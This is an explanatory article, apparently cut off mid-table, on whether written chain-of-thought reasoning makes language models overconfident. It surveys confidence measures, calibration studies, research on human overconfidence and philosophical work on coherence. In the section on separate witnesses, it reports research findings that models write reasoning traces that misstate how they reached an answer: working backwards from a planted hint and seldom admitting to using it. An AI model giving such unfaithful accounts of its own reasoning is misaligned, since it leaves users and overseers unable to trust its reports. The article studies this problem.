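# Does a coherent chain of thought make language models overconfident?

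## The claim, and how a model's confidence is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. The model's confidence in its answer is either a percentage it reports or a figure researchers calculate from the probabilities it computes as it writes. People use that confidence to decide which answers to check. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and one proposed cause is the written reasoning itself. If the steps form a convincing account, the model's confidence may depend on how well they fit together rather than on how likely the answer is to be right.

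An invented example shows the worry. A user asks a model in which month the Earth comes closest to the Sun. The model writes that the Sun heats the Earth, that a nearer source of heat delivers more of it, that the hottest weather arrives in July, and that the Earth must therefore be closest in July. It answers "July" and reports 95% confidence. Each step leads to the next, and a reader could repeat the argument from memory. But the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, and in July it is near its farthest point. (The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, which is why Australia has its summer in January.)

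### How a model writes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program then picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete, so each token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model wrote.

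A chain of thought, or trace for short, is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, defined it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer", so coherence was part of the idea from the start. The researchers put a few worked problems into the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model imitated the pattern on a new problem. This might help because a longer trace gives the model more computation to spend on a problem with more steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47% in the early work, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers soon found that the worked problems were optional. According to *A Survey of Large Language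 Models* (2023), an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a trace.

Developers train reasoning models to write long traces without being prompted to, and these traces also differ in kind from those of ordinary models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes traces that explore alternative approaches, check answers and turn back from dead ends, with phrases like "I think" and "maybe" that ordinary models seldom write. On the question about the Earth and the Sun, a reasoning model might write that July is midwinter in Australia, then drop the idea that distance sets the seasons. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, these traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI charges developers for the traces but does not show them.

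Hidden reasoning makes it hard to compare a model's confidence before and after it reasons, because the model may reason even when asked for a direct answer. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) asked six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for direct answers. At their default settings, they still produced hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of the queries, depending on the model and the question set. The lowest reasoning setting removed the hidden tokens in some models and only reduced their number in others. In Claude Opus 5.5, the share of queries with hidden reasoning fell from 77.6% to 22.8% on one set. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are better for a clean comparison because the researcher controls every token that comes before the answer.

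### Four measures of confidence

The most direct measure is the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer, given everything written before them. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.648. Long answers get low scores simply because they are long, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.87 in this example.

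The probability a model gives an answer depends heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Only the instruction differed, and neither version included a trace. When a model does write a trace before its answer, the trace becomes a very large part of the preceding text.

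A researcher can also give the answer back to the model and ask whether it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, asked for "yes" or "no" and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so that other possible tokens did not distort the score. If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

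Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked, as a number or in words. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a scale from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Yoon and colleagues gave models ten bins to choose from, each pairing a phrase with a span of probabilities. The lowest bin, "Almost no chance", covers probabilities up to 0.1, and the highest, "Almost certain", covers those from 0.9 upwards. The model generates the text "95%" by the same process that produced the sentence about July, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match the answer probability.

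To measure agreement, the researcher asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling so that the traces can differ, and calculates the share of runs that end in the most common answer. Welch and colleagues use ten runs. If eight end in "July" and two in "January", the agreement is 0.8, whatever reasoning the traces contain.

| Measure | What it captures | Token probabilities needed? | Runs per question |
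|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | How predictable the answer is after all the text before it | Yes | One |
| Probability of "yes" | How far the model favours "yes" over "no" when asked if the answer is right | Yes | One, plus a short follow-up |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase that the model writes | No | One |
| Agreement | How often separate runs end in the same answer | No | Many |

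Few providers of closed models reveal token probabilities, which limits what outsiders can study. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped them for its reasoning models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent a test request to the models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities. For the most capable models, outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on stated confidence, or pay for repeated runs and use agreement.

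### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, commonly ten, and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by group size. Because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, a high ECE can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Studies of overconfidence therefore also need the signed difference, mean confidence minus accuracy.

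The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25.

Reasoning can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without reasoning, gets 60 right, and has a mean confidence of 0.70. With reasoning, it gets 70 right and has a mean confidence of 0.95. The gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy has grown from 0.10 to 0.25.

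The Brier score penalizes a gap between confidence and accuracy. In the simple case where a model gives every answer the same confidence c and has accuracy a, its score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The term a(1 − a) reflects how uncertain the outcomes are, and (c − a)² is the penalty for the gap.

- Before reasoning: 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25.
- After reasoning: 0.21 + 0.0625 = 0.2725.

The model now gets more questions right, but its score is worse because the penalty for the gap grew by more than the uncertainty shrank. Judged by accuracy alone, the reasoning would look like an improvement.

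Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is "indifferent to calibration", as Kadavath and colleagues put it in their glossary.

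A model can be overconfident and still have a perfect AUROC. If the 70 right answers in the example above get a confidence of 0.98 and the 30 wrong ones get 0.88, the mean is still 0.95 and the overconfidence is still 0.25. A user who sees 88% on a wrong answer could reasonably feel misled. But every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a user who knew about the pattern could discard all answers below 0.9 and be left with no errors. Conversely, a model that assigns 0.70 confidence to every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

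Real models fall between these extremes. Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model without reasoning training, on factual questions. It got 51.7% right. Its stated confidence had a very poor ECE of 0.297, but an AUROC of 0.720, well above chance. A result that reasoning "damages confidence" could thus concern the level of the scores, their order, or both. Lowering every score by the same rule can correct the level but not the order, because the ranking stays the same.

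### The claim in four premises

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) states the claim explicitly. In its account, a language model settles on a hypothesis in the first few tokens of a trace. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the text increasingly supports that hypothesis. The model's stated confidence rises with the trace's internal consistency, but whether the answer is right depends only on the starting hypothesis. A longer trace therefore raises confidence without improving accuracy.

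They assume that link between consistency and confidence. In their experiment, they put 47 trick questions mainly to the small model Llama 3.1 8B and tracked stated confidence and accuracy as they allowed longer traces. They concede that real models sometimes revise the starting hypothesis partway through. The study is useful for its clear statement of the idea, but much less useful as proof.

Taken apart, the claim needs four premises:

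1. A trace can be coherent and still lead to a wrong answer.
2. Confidence rises after reasoning even when the answer is wrong.
3. The coherence of the trace causes the rise.
4. The rise is larger than any gain in accuracy.

The July example shows that a trace can be coherent and wrong, but experiments are needed to find out how often models write such traces. Testing premises 2 and 4 requires measuring confidence and accuracy with and without a trace, which is fairly easy on open-weight models. Premise 4 is necessary for the claim of overconfidence because if reasoning raised accuracy as much as confidence, the added confidence would be justified.

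Premise 3 is the hardest to test because coherence seldom appears without other properties that could also affect confidence. Narrative coherence would have to mean how well the statements of a trace fit into one connected causal account that leads to its conclusion. The trace about July is coherent in this sense, but it is also one-sided, with nothing that counts against July, and it names July twice before the final answer. Any of these three properties could raise the model's confidence. Repetition is a serious alternative explanation, since Welch and colleagues find that once a trace has settled on an answer, the probability of that answer climbs whether or not it is correct.

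To isolate coherence, an experimenter would need pairs of traces that are equally long, equally one-sided and mention the answer equally often, but differ in whether their statements connect. One trace would connect heat to distance and distance to July. The other would make unconnected remarks, such as that beaches fill up in July and that shops sell more fans. Such pairs are hard to write because removing the causal links also tends to weaken the support for the answer. Comparing traces that models produce on their own is easier, but easy questions probably lead to coherent traces, high confidence and right answers, so coherence and confidence would rise together even if neither affected the other.

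Hiremath and Hiremath suggest scoring consistency by, for example, the share of tokens that reinforce the starting hypothesis. This score has the same problem. The loose remarks about beaches and fans could score as high as the causal chain, so it comes closer to measuring one-sidedness than coherence.

The remedy also depends on which of these properties raises the model's confidence. If confidence rises because the trace repeats its answer, deleting the repetitions before measuring confidence should remove much of the excess. If it rises because the trace is coherent, deleting them would change little, and a developer would have to make the model look for evidence against its own reasoning.

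## Coherence, and when it is evidence of truth

Researchers use "coherent" for at least six properties of a model's output. The claim about overconfidence concerns one, narrative coherence, and evidence about the others may not be relevant to it.

### Six properties that go by the same name

The trace about the Earth and the Sun has narrative coherence, because each step gives a reason for the next, up to the conclusion.

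Logical consistency is a weaker requirement than coherence. A text is consistent if all its statements could be true together. For example, the statements "beaches fill up in July" and "shops sell more fans in July" are consistent, but together they do not explain anything.

Fluency, or how smoothly a text reads, is a poor guide to whether its parts connect. A fluent sentence can also be false, such as "July is hot because the Earth is closest to the Sun." Researchers often estimate fluency with perplexity, which is low when a language model gives each successive word a high probability. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison in which people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and ChatGPT-4.0, wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The models' stories had substantially lower perplexity, but people scored higher on all but one coherence metric.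 After a change of prompt, the models approached them on only some aspects of coherence.

Agreement belongs to a set of runs and not to any one trace, so ten traces could agree on "July" for ten unrelated reasons.

Coherence of probabilities means that the confidence figures themselves are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, and 0.50 that it is closest in January or February. If January is right, "January or February" is right too, so either 0.60 is too high or 0.50 is too low. A bettor could sell the model a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the month is January, and buy from it for $0.50 a ticket that pays $1 if it is either month. The bettor makes at least $0.10, because the ticket for either month pays out whenever the January ticket does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

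*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces CoherenceBench, a test for violations of this kind. Models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, even with methods of estimating confidence that appeared well calibrated. Common fixes for calibration left the violations unchanged, and a chain of thought made confidence more useful but not coherent. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for every Dutch book a bettor could make against it, which improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did. But coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. A model that gives July 0.95 and all other months together 0.05 offers no Dutch book on that question, even if the correct answer is another month.

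A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that the model combined exact addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, a tidy and mathematically sound explanation that leaves out part of the computation.

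An error that Barez and colleagues describe separates several of these properties within one trace. Take a right triangle with sides of 5 cm and 12 cm next to the right angle. A model calculates the longest side as 16 cm, which is wrong. It then adds a longest side of 13 cm, which is right, and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm without ever mentioning the change. Here is how that trace compares with the one about the Sun:

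| Property | Trace about the Sun | Trace about the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | High | High |
| Logical consistency | High | Low: the same side is 16 cm and 13 cm |
| Narrative coherence | High | Broken at one step: the answer does not follow from 16 cm |
| Faithfulness | Impossible to tell from the text | Low: an unwritten computation gave 13 cm |
| Answer | Wrong | Right |

A reader who judged by coherence alone would trust the wrong trace. The table omits agreement and the coherence of probabilities because measuring them takes more runs or more questions.

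### Coherence and confidence in people

The idea that a good story inflates confidence comes from psychology. People are often overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that in earlier studies, people who were absolutely certain of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. These people were willing to bet money that they were right.

One explanation is that people judge how well the evidence matches a conclusion and neglect how good the evidence is. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave participants short personality sketches of five schoolboys and asked which of nine fields each had later chosen for graduate study. They told one group of 55 people that such guesses are right about 55% of the time, and another group of 50 that they are right about 27% of the time. Participants then estimated the probability that their own first choice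 was correct. The first group's estimates averaged 0.70. The second group's averaged 0.56, which was lower but still about twice the accuracy they had been told to expect.

Kahneman and Tversky called this the illusion of validity and argued that consistent evidence makes it worse. For example, people predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. To test this, they asked participants to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. The scores in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were uncorrelated. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well. Participants were more confident in their predictions from the correlated pair.

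Statistically, they should have been less confident. If two tests each correlate r with grades and ρ with each other, the best prediction from both correlates √(2r² / (1 + ρ)) with grades. With r = 0.4, two uncorrelated tests reach 0.57. Two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42, hardly better than the 0.40 of a single test, because the second score mostly repeats the first. The difference in confidence was clear (t = 4.80, with 129 degrees of freedom), but the paper doesn't report average ratings, so the size of the difference is unknown.

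People can know about this problem and still be overconfident. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973; published in *Science* in 1974), Tversky and Kahneman noted that psychologists often feel sure of the judgments they make from selection interviews, even when they know the large literature showing that such interviews predict poorly.

The conjunction fallacy is closer to narrative coherence because it involves adding causes to a story. Two things can never be more likely to both be true than either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some rated a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, while others rated an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The geometric mean of the estimates was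 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though any such flood in California is also a flood in North America.

Experts made the same error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Those who read only about the suspension put its chance at 0.14%. Those who read about a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension put the chance of both at 0.47%.

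The most useful experiment for the question about traces removed the causal link between two details and kept everything else the same. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was wrongly chosen by 58% of them. They then gave 90 students a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G. The added detail was just as likely as before, but it no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%. Removing the link therefore eliminated only half of the errors.

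Some researchers object that participants understood the questions differently from the experimenters. In the best-known problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and 85% of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each statement on a scale, which makes that reading less natural, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The objection is weaker for the flood question, because each student saw only one version. But the error rate does depend on the setting, and it fell to 56% when people chose which statement to bet on and to 36% when graduate students with several statistics courses did the rating task.

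The fallacy does not apply directly to traces. Participants in these studies rated the whole story, including the earthquake, whereas a model usually gives its confidence in the answer alone. Adding a step to a trace does not make "July" less likely to be right, since an answer can be true even if every reason for it is false. The comparison works better when the argument is the only support for the answer. If an argument has five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An extra step may make the argument seem more complete, but it is also another step that could be wrong.

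People also become more confident when they write the story themselves. Koehler's review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who explain or imagine a possibility then express more confidence that it is true. Tešić and Hahn later described this result as consistent. Koehler proposes that people briefly assume the possibility is true in order to do the task, and then judge how well it would account for the evidence. On this account, the assumption changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and look for information, all at the expense of the alternatives.

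If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they produce a good story, so even the human evidence does not clearly show that coherence is the cause. Similarly, a language model might become overconfident because its chain of thought adopts an answer early and reasons from it, rather than because the chain is coherent. Models may have picked up human habits of judgment from human writing, but only experiments on models can show that.

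### Ten suspects and two witnesses

The studies of people explain why coherence is persuasive, but coherence might also be a good reason to believe something. Detectives are right to take matching testimony seriously. Philosophers have argued about when a coherent set of beliefs or reports is likely to be true.

Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is an influential defence of coherence. BonJour held at the time that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, without resting on beliefs that need no support. An obvious objection is that a novel can be coherent too. BonJour replied that a person's beliefs have to keep absorbing new observations, many of them unwelcome. If the beliefs stay coherent for a long time despite this, he argued, the best explanation is that they are roughly true. He also argued that witnesses who are each unreliable would be unlikely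 to tell the same story unless it were true.

A small calculation shows when that works. A crime has ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise names one of the other nine at random, so the witness names each innocent suspect with probability 0.6 / 9, or about 0.067. The witness is six times as likely to name the culprit as any particular innocent suspect.

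- **One report.** Before any testimony, the odds that a given suspect is guilty are 1 to 9. A report naming that suspect multiplies them by 6, giving 6 to 9, a probability of 0.40.
- **Two independent reports.** A second witness, who has not spoken to the first, names the same suspect. The odds are now 36 to 9, a probability of 0.80.
- **A copied report.** The second witness simply repeats whatever the first one said. The reports would match whoever was guilty, so the match adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.40.

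The two matching statements are equally coherent whether or not the second witness copied, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.80 comes only from their origin. Even a 10% chance that the second witness copied lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.66, and a 50% chance lowers it to 0.47.

Independence is not enough either. If both witnesses pick a suspect at random, a guilty suspect is no more likely to be named than an innocent one, and two matching reports leave the probability that the named suspect is guilty at 0.10. Erik Olsson argued against BonJour in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement can amplify the credibility of separate reports only if they already have some.

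Coherence does not guarantee a higher probability even when both conditions hold. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared sets of reports from independent, equally reliable sources. They proved that no measure of coherence can rank all such sets so that the more coherent set is always more probable. For some pairs, which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are, and that cannot be determined from coherence alone. BonJour eventually abandoned the coherence theory, but his argument still supports the conditional claim that coherence is evidence of truth to the extent that the parts come from separate sources, each with some tendency to be right.

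### Whether the steps of a trace are separate witnesses

On the face of it, the steps of a trace are much more like the copying witness. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person in front of a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, and only the text on the board carries over to the next. A model partway through a trace is in the same position, so everything it writes depends on what it has already written.

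Dependence alone does not make a step worthless, because a detective's later findings depend on earlier ones too. What matters is whether the step would have come out differently if the answer were wrong. In terms of odds:

odds after the step = odds before × P(step, if the answer is right) / P(step, if the answer is wrong)

Both probabilities take the text so far as given. For the copying witness the ratio is 1, and the odds do not move.

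By this standard, the trace about the Sun contains almost no evidence. "The hottest weather arrives in July" is true in the northern hemisphere whichever month the Earth is closest to the Sun, so it is not evidence for July. "The Earth must therefore be closest in July" follows from the steps before it, and the model would have written it whether or not it was true. The fact that July is midwinter in Australia counts against the answer, because it would be surprising if distance caused the seasons. The model could have recalled this fact at any point.

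Some steps do bring in something new:

- **A calculation.** By writing down an intermediate result and building on it, as Levy and colleagues point out, a model can solve problems that need more computation than it can do for one token. The result may contradict what the model would have guessed at the start.
- **A check.** Putting x = 7 back into 3x + 5 = 26 gives 21 + 5 = 26. Most wrong values of x would fail.
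- **A retrieved fact.** If the model looks up the date in an astronomical almanac, any errors in the almanac have nothing to do with the errors in the trace.

Passing a check is stronger evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers fail the check more often. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model then checks it. If right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or 0.93. But if the model also writes "this checks out" after 90% of its wrong answers, a pass raises it only to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.36), or 0.61, even though the trace could be word for word the same.

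A model may also write out a calculation that it didn't use to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation with several steps that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. Models usually don't mention using such hints. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

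The triangle example shows the opposite problem. The model had a correct value that the written steps did not supply, so high confidence in 30 cm might have been reasonable even though the trace did not justify it. A reader who sees only the text cannot reliably tell how much evidence the model had. When several traces are sampled separately, they cannot copy each other, but the same model writes them all and can repeat the same mistake.

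### Whether models can recognize coherence

Coherence can raise a model's confidence only if something in the model responds to it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from earlier research on human readers. The stories in each pair are nearly identical, but in one an early passage conflicts with a later sentence. In the title story, Mary is a vegetarian and then orders a cheeseburger.

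To look for the conflict inside six open models, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two versions apart. They ran it at the sentence where the conflict occurs and again at the end of the story. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also asked each model to rate the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

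| Model | Probe accuracy at the conflict | Probe accuracy at the end | Mean rating, coherent stories | Mean rating, incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |

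All six models had a clear internal signal at the moment of conflict, but it was weaker by the end of the story and often hardly affected the ratings. Asking for a simple "true" or "false" did not help. Reasoning did not reliably help either, and the reasoning models sometimes reported contradictions where there were none. Qwen3 8B, for instance, flagged it as odd that a character who takes walks also does other exercise.

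The internal signals were stronger when an event clashed with its setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human readers took about the same time to read both kinds of sentence (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds). de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what the story has established. If so, a model might be more likely to miss a contradiction within a trace than one between the trace and common knowledge.

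The study has clear limits. The probe had an advantage over the ratings because the researchers trained it on labelled examples and specified where to apply it. It may also have detected surprise rather than incoherence. The models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the conflicts test consistency within a story, not whether a chain of causes supports a conclusion.

Still, the results make it less plausible that stated confidence in models like these follows fine differences in the coherence of their traces, since the models could barely separate coherent stories from contradictory ones when asked directly. The ratings better fit a pattern of nearly constant confidence. Even the contradictory stories scored above the neutral point of 4 with every model, and a model that judged its own reasoning as generously would be confident nearly all the time. The answer probability could still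 respond to signals that the ratings miss, because it comes straight from the internal activations.

A model's explanations can also be coherent but wrong about the world. The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models tend towards lovely explanations. Chacón Sartori tested models on two engineering tasks, choosing settings to make a program run faster and adjusting the training of a neural network. In each of a trial's ten rounds, the model explained its choice, and Chacón Sartori compared the explanation with the measurements that followed.

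On the first task, 72% of the model's actions succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that its changes would help the processor find data in its fast memory more often. The program did get faster, by at most 1.3%, but the rate of failed lookups stayed at about 22.2%. On the second task, 90% of the explanations matched, but only 60% of the actions succeeded. In one round, the model correctly diagnosed that training had become unstable, but its fix raised the error measure from 0.77 to 1.17.

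Chacón Sartori concludes that greater coherence can accompany weaker grounding in reality. The experiment cannot support that conclusion because it never measured coherence. It assumed that every explanation was equally coherent because the output format forced the model to link its observations, hypotheses and actions, but a model can follow that format and still give a hypothesis that doesn't fit. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much the model can observe, and Chacón Sartori estimates that the match rates could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. The experiment also did not examine confidence. Its results do support the first premise of the claim, that an orderly explanation can be wrong, since more than half of the explanations on the first task were wrong.

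## Confidence before and after reasoning

Writing an orderly explanation makes a model overconfident only if it raises the model's confidence in wrong answers (premise 2) and raises its overall confidence by more than it raises accuracy (premise 4). An orderly explanation can therefore be wrong without making the model overconfident.

### The same questions, with and without a trace

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' answers with and without a chain of thought. Five were open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to think in at least three steps and end with the letter. They measured confidence as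 the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

Accuracy and confidence both rose when the models wrote a trace. The rise in confidence was statistically significant in all seven models (p < 10⁻¹⁰ for each). Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, as premise 2 requires, and more for the wrong ones.

The larger rise in confidence for wrong answers may only mean that they started lower and had more room to rise. Suppose right answers start at a confidence of 0.90 and wrong ones at 0.60, and a trace multiplies the odds of every answer by 8. Confidence in the right answers then rises to 0.99 (from odds of 9 to 72), and confidence in the wrong ones rises to 0.92 (from odds of 1.5 to 12). Wrong answers gain 0.32 and right ones only 0.09, although the odds of both grew by the same factor and the right answers still rank higher.

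For premise 4, the useful figures are the calibration errors. Fu and colleagues calculated the ECE on all questions, and again on only those questions where a model chose the same option with and without a trace:

| Model | All questions: direct | All questions: with trace | Same answer: direct | Same answer: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
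| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, the trace made calibration worse in the five open models, though only slightly in Gemma, and better in the two OpenAI models. The Brier score improved in both OpenAI models and in Gemma, and got worse in the other four. So premise 4 holds for only some of these models, even on one benchmark with one measure of confidence.

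Questions that the model answered the same way before and after reasoning make a cleaner test, because accuracy on them cannot change. Extra confidence on these questions is justified only if the model was underconfident before reasoning. The ECE rose in all seven models, by a large amount in the two Llama models and a tiny amount in GPT-4o, whose Brier score on these questions stayed at 0.17.

Confidence rose in nearly every subject, and most of the largest increases were in the sciences. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, a reasoning trace hardly helped accuracy and often lowered it, yet confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably. A user who asks for step-by-step reasoning on such a question may get a more confident answer that is no more likely to be correct.

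One weakness of the design is that the two prompts differ in more than the trace. Kim and Kang found that changing the instruction alone can greatly change the probability of a fixed answer, so part of the rise could come from the wording. The worked example in the step-by-step prompt also ends with "the correct answer", and a model that copies this pattern uses the phrase to introduce its chosen letter. Welch and colleagues found that an answer's probability rises once a trace has settled on it, which would then explain much of the rise, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

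### Two sample traces

Fu and colleagues suggest that a convincing reasoning trace makes the answer it supports more probable as the next token, much as explaining an answer makes people surer of it. They did not score the traces for coherence. They printed two of them, and neither is a simple case of coherence making the model certain.

In the first, the question is which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model calls every option a symptom, including bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat, but it then correctly answers "bradycardia". Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it gave the same answer directly, even though the reasoning contradicts that answer.

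The second question describes two acts and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards. The narrator tells a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and spends the grocery money on cannabis. The model judged the first act acceptable and the second wrong. Its answer follows from these judgments but is incorrect. The model gave that answer a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning.

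The anaphylaxis trace shows that confidence can rise even when the reasoning is incoherent. The moral trace shows that a coherent argument doesn't always push the answer probability to its ceiling, though 94% is still far too high for a wrong answer. But the researchers chose both examples by hand, so the examples can't show how often either result occurs, or whether coherent traces raise confidence more than incoherent ones on average. The gap between 94% and 99% is also hard to interpret because the two figures come from different questions. The model may have detected a flaw in its reasoning, or moral questions may simply leave more doubt.

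### Stated confidence and the difficulty of the test

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered a plan to check both token probabilities and stated confidence against accuracy. During the study, they noticed that if a trace already contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of C at the end is heavily biased. They therefore put the token probabilities in an appendix and relied on stated confidence. For the three models that supplied both measures, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, which was often slightly better calibrated.

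The study covers 11 models and six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But the direction of the error depended on the test, as the results for two of the models show:

| Test | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: stated confidence | o3 (reasoning): accuracy | o3 (reasoning): stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
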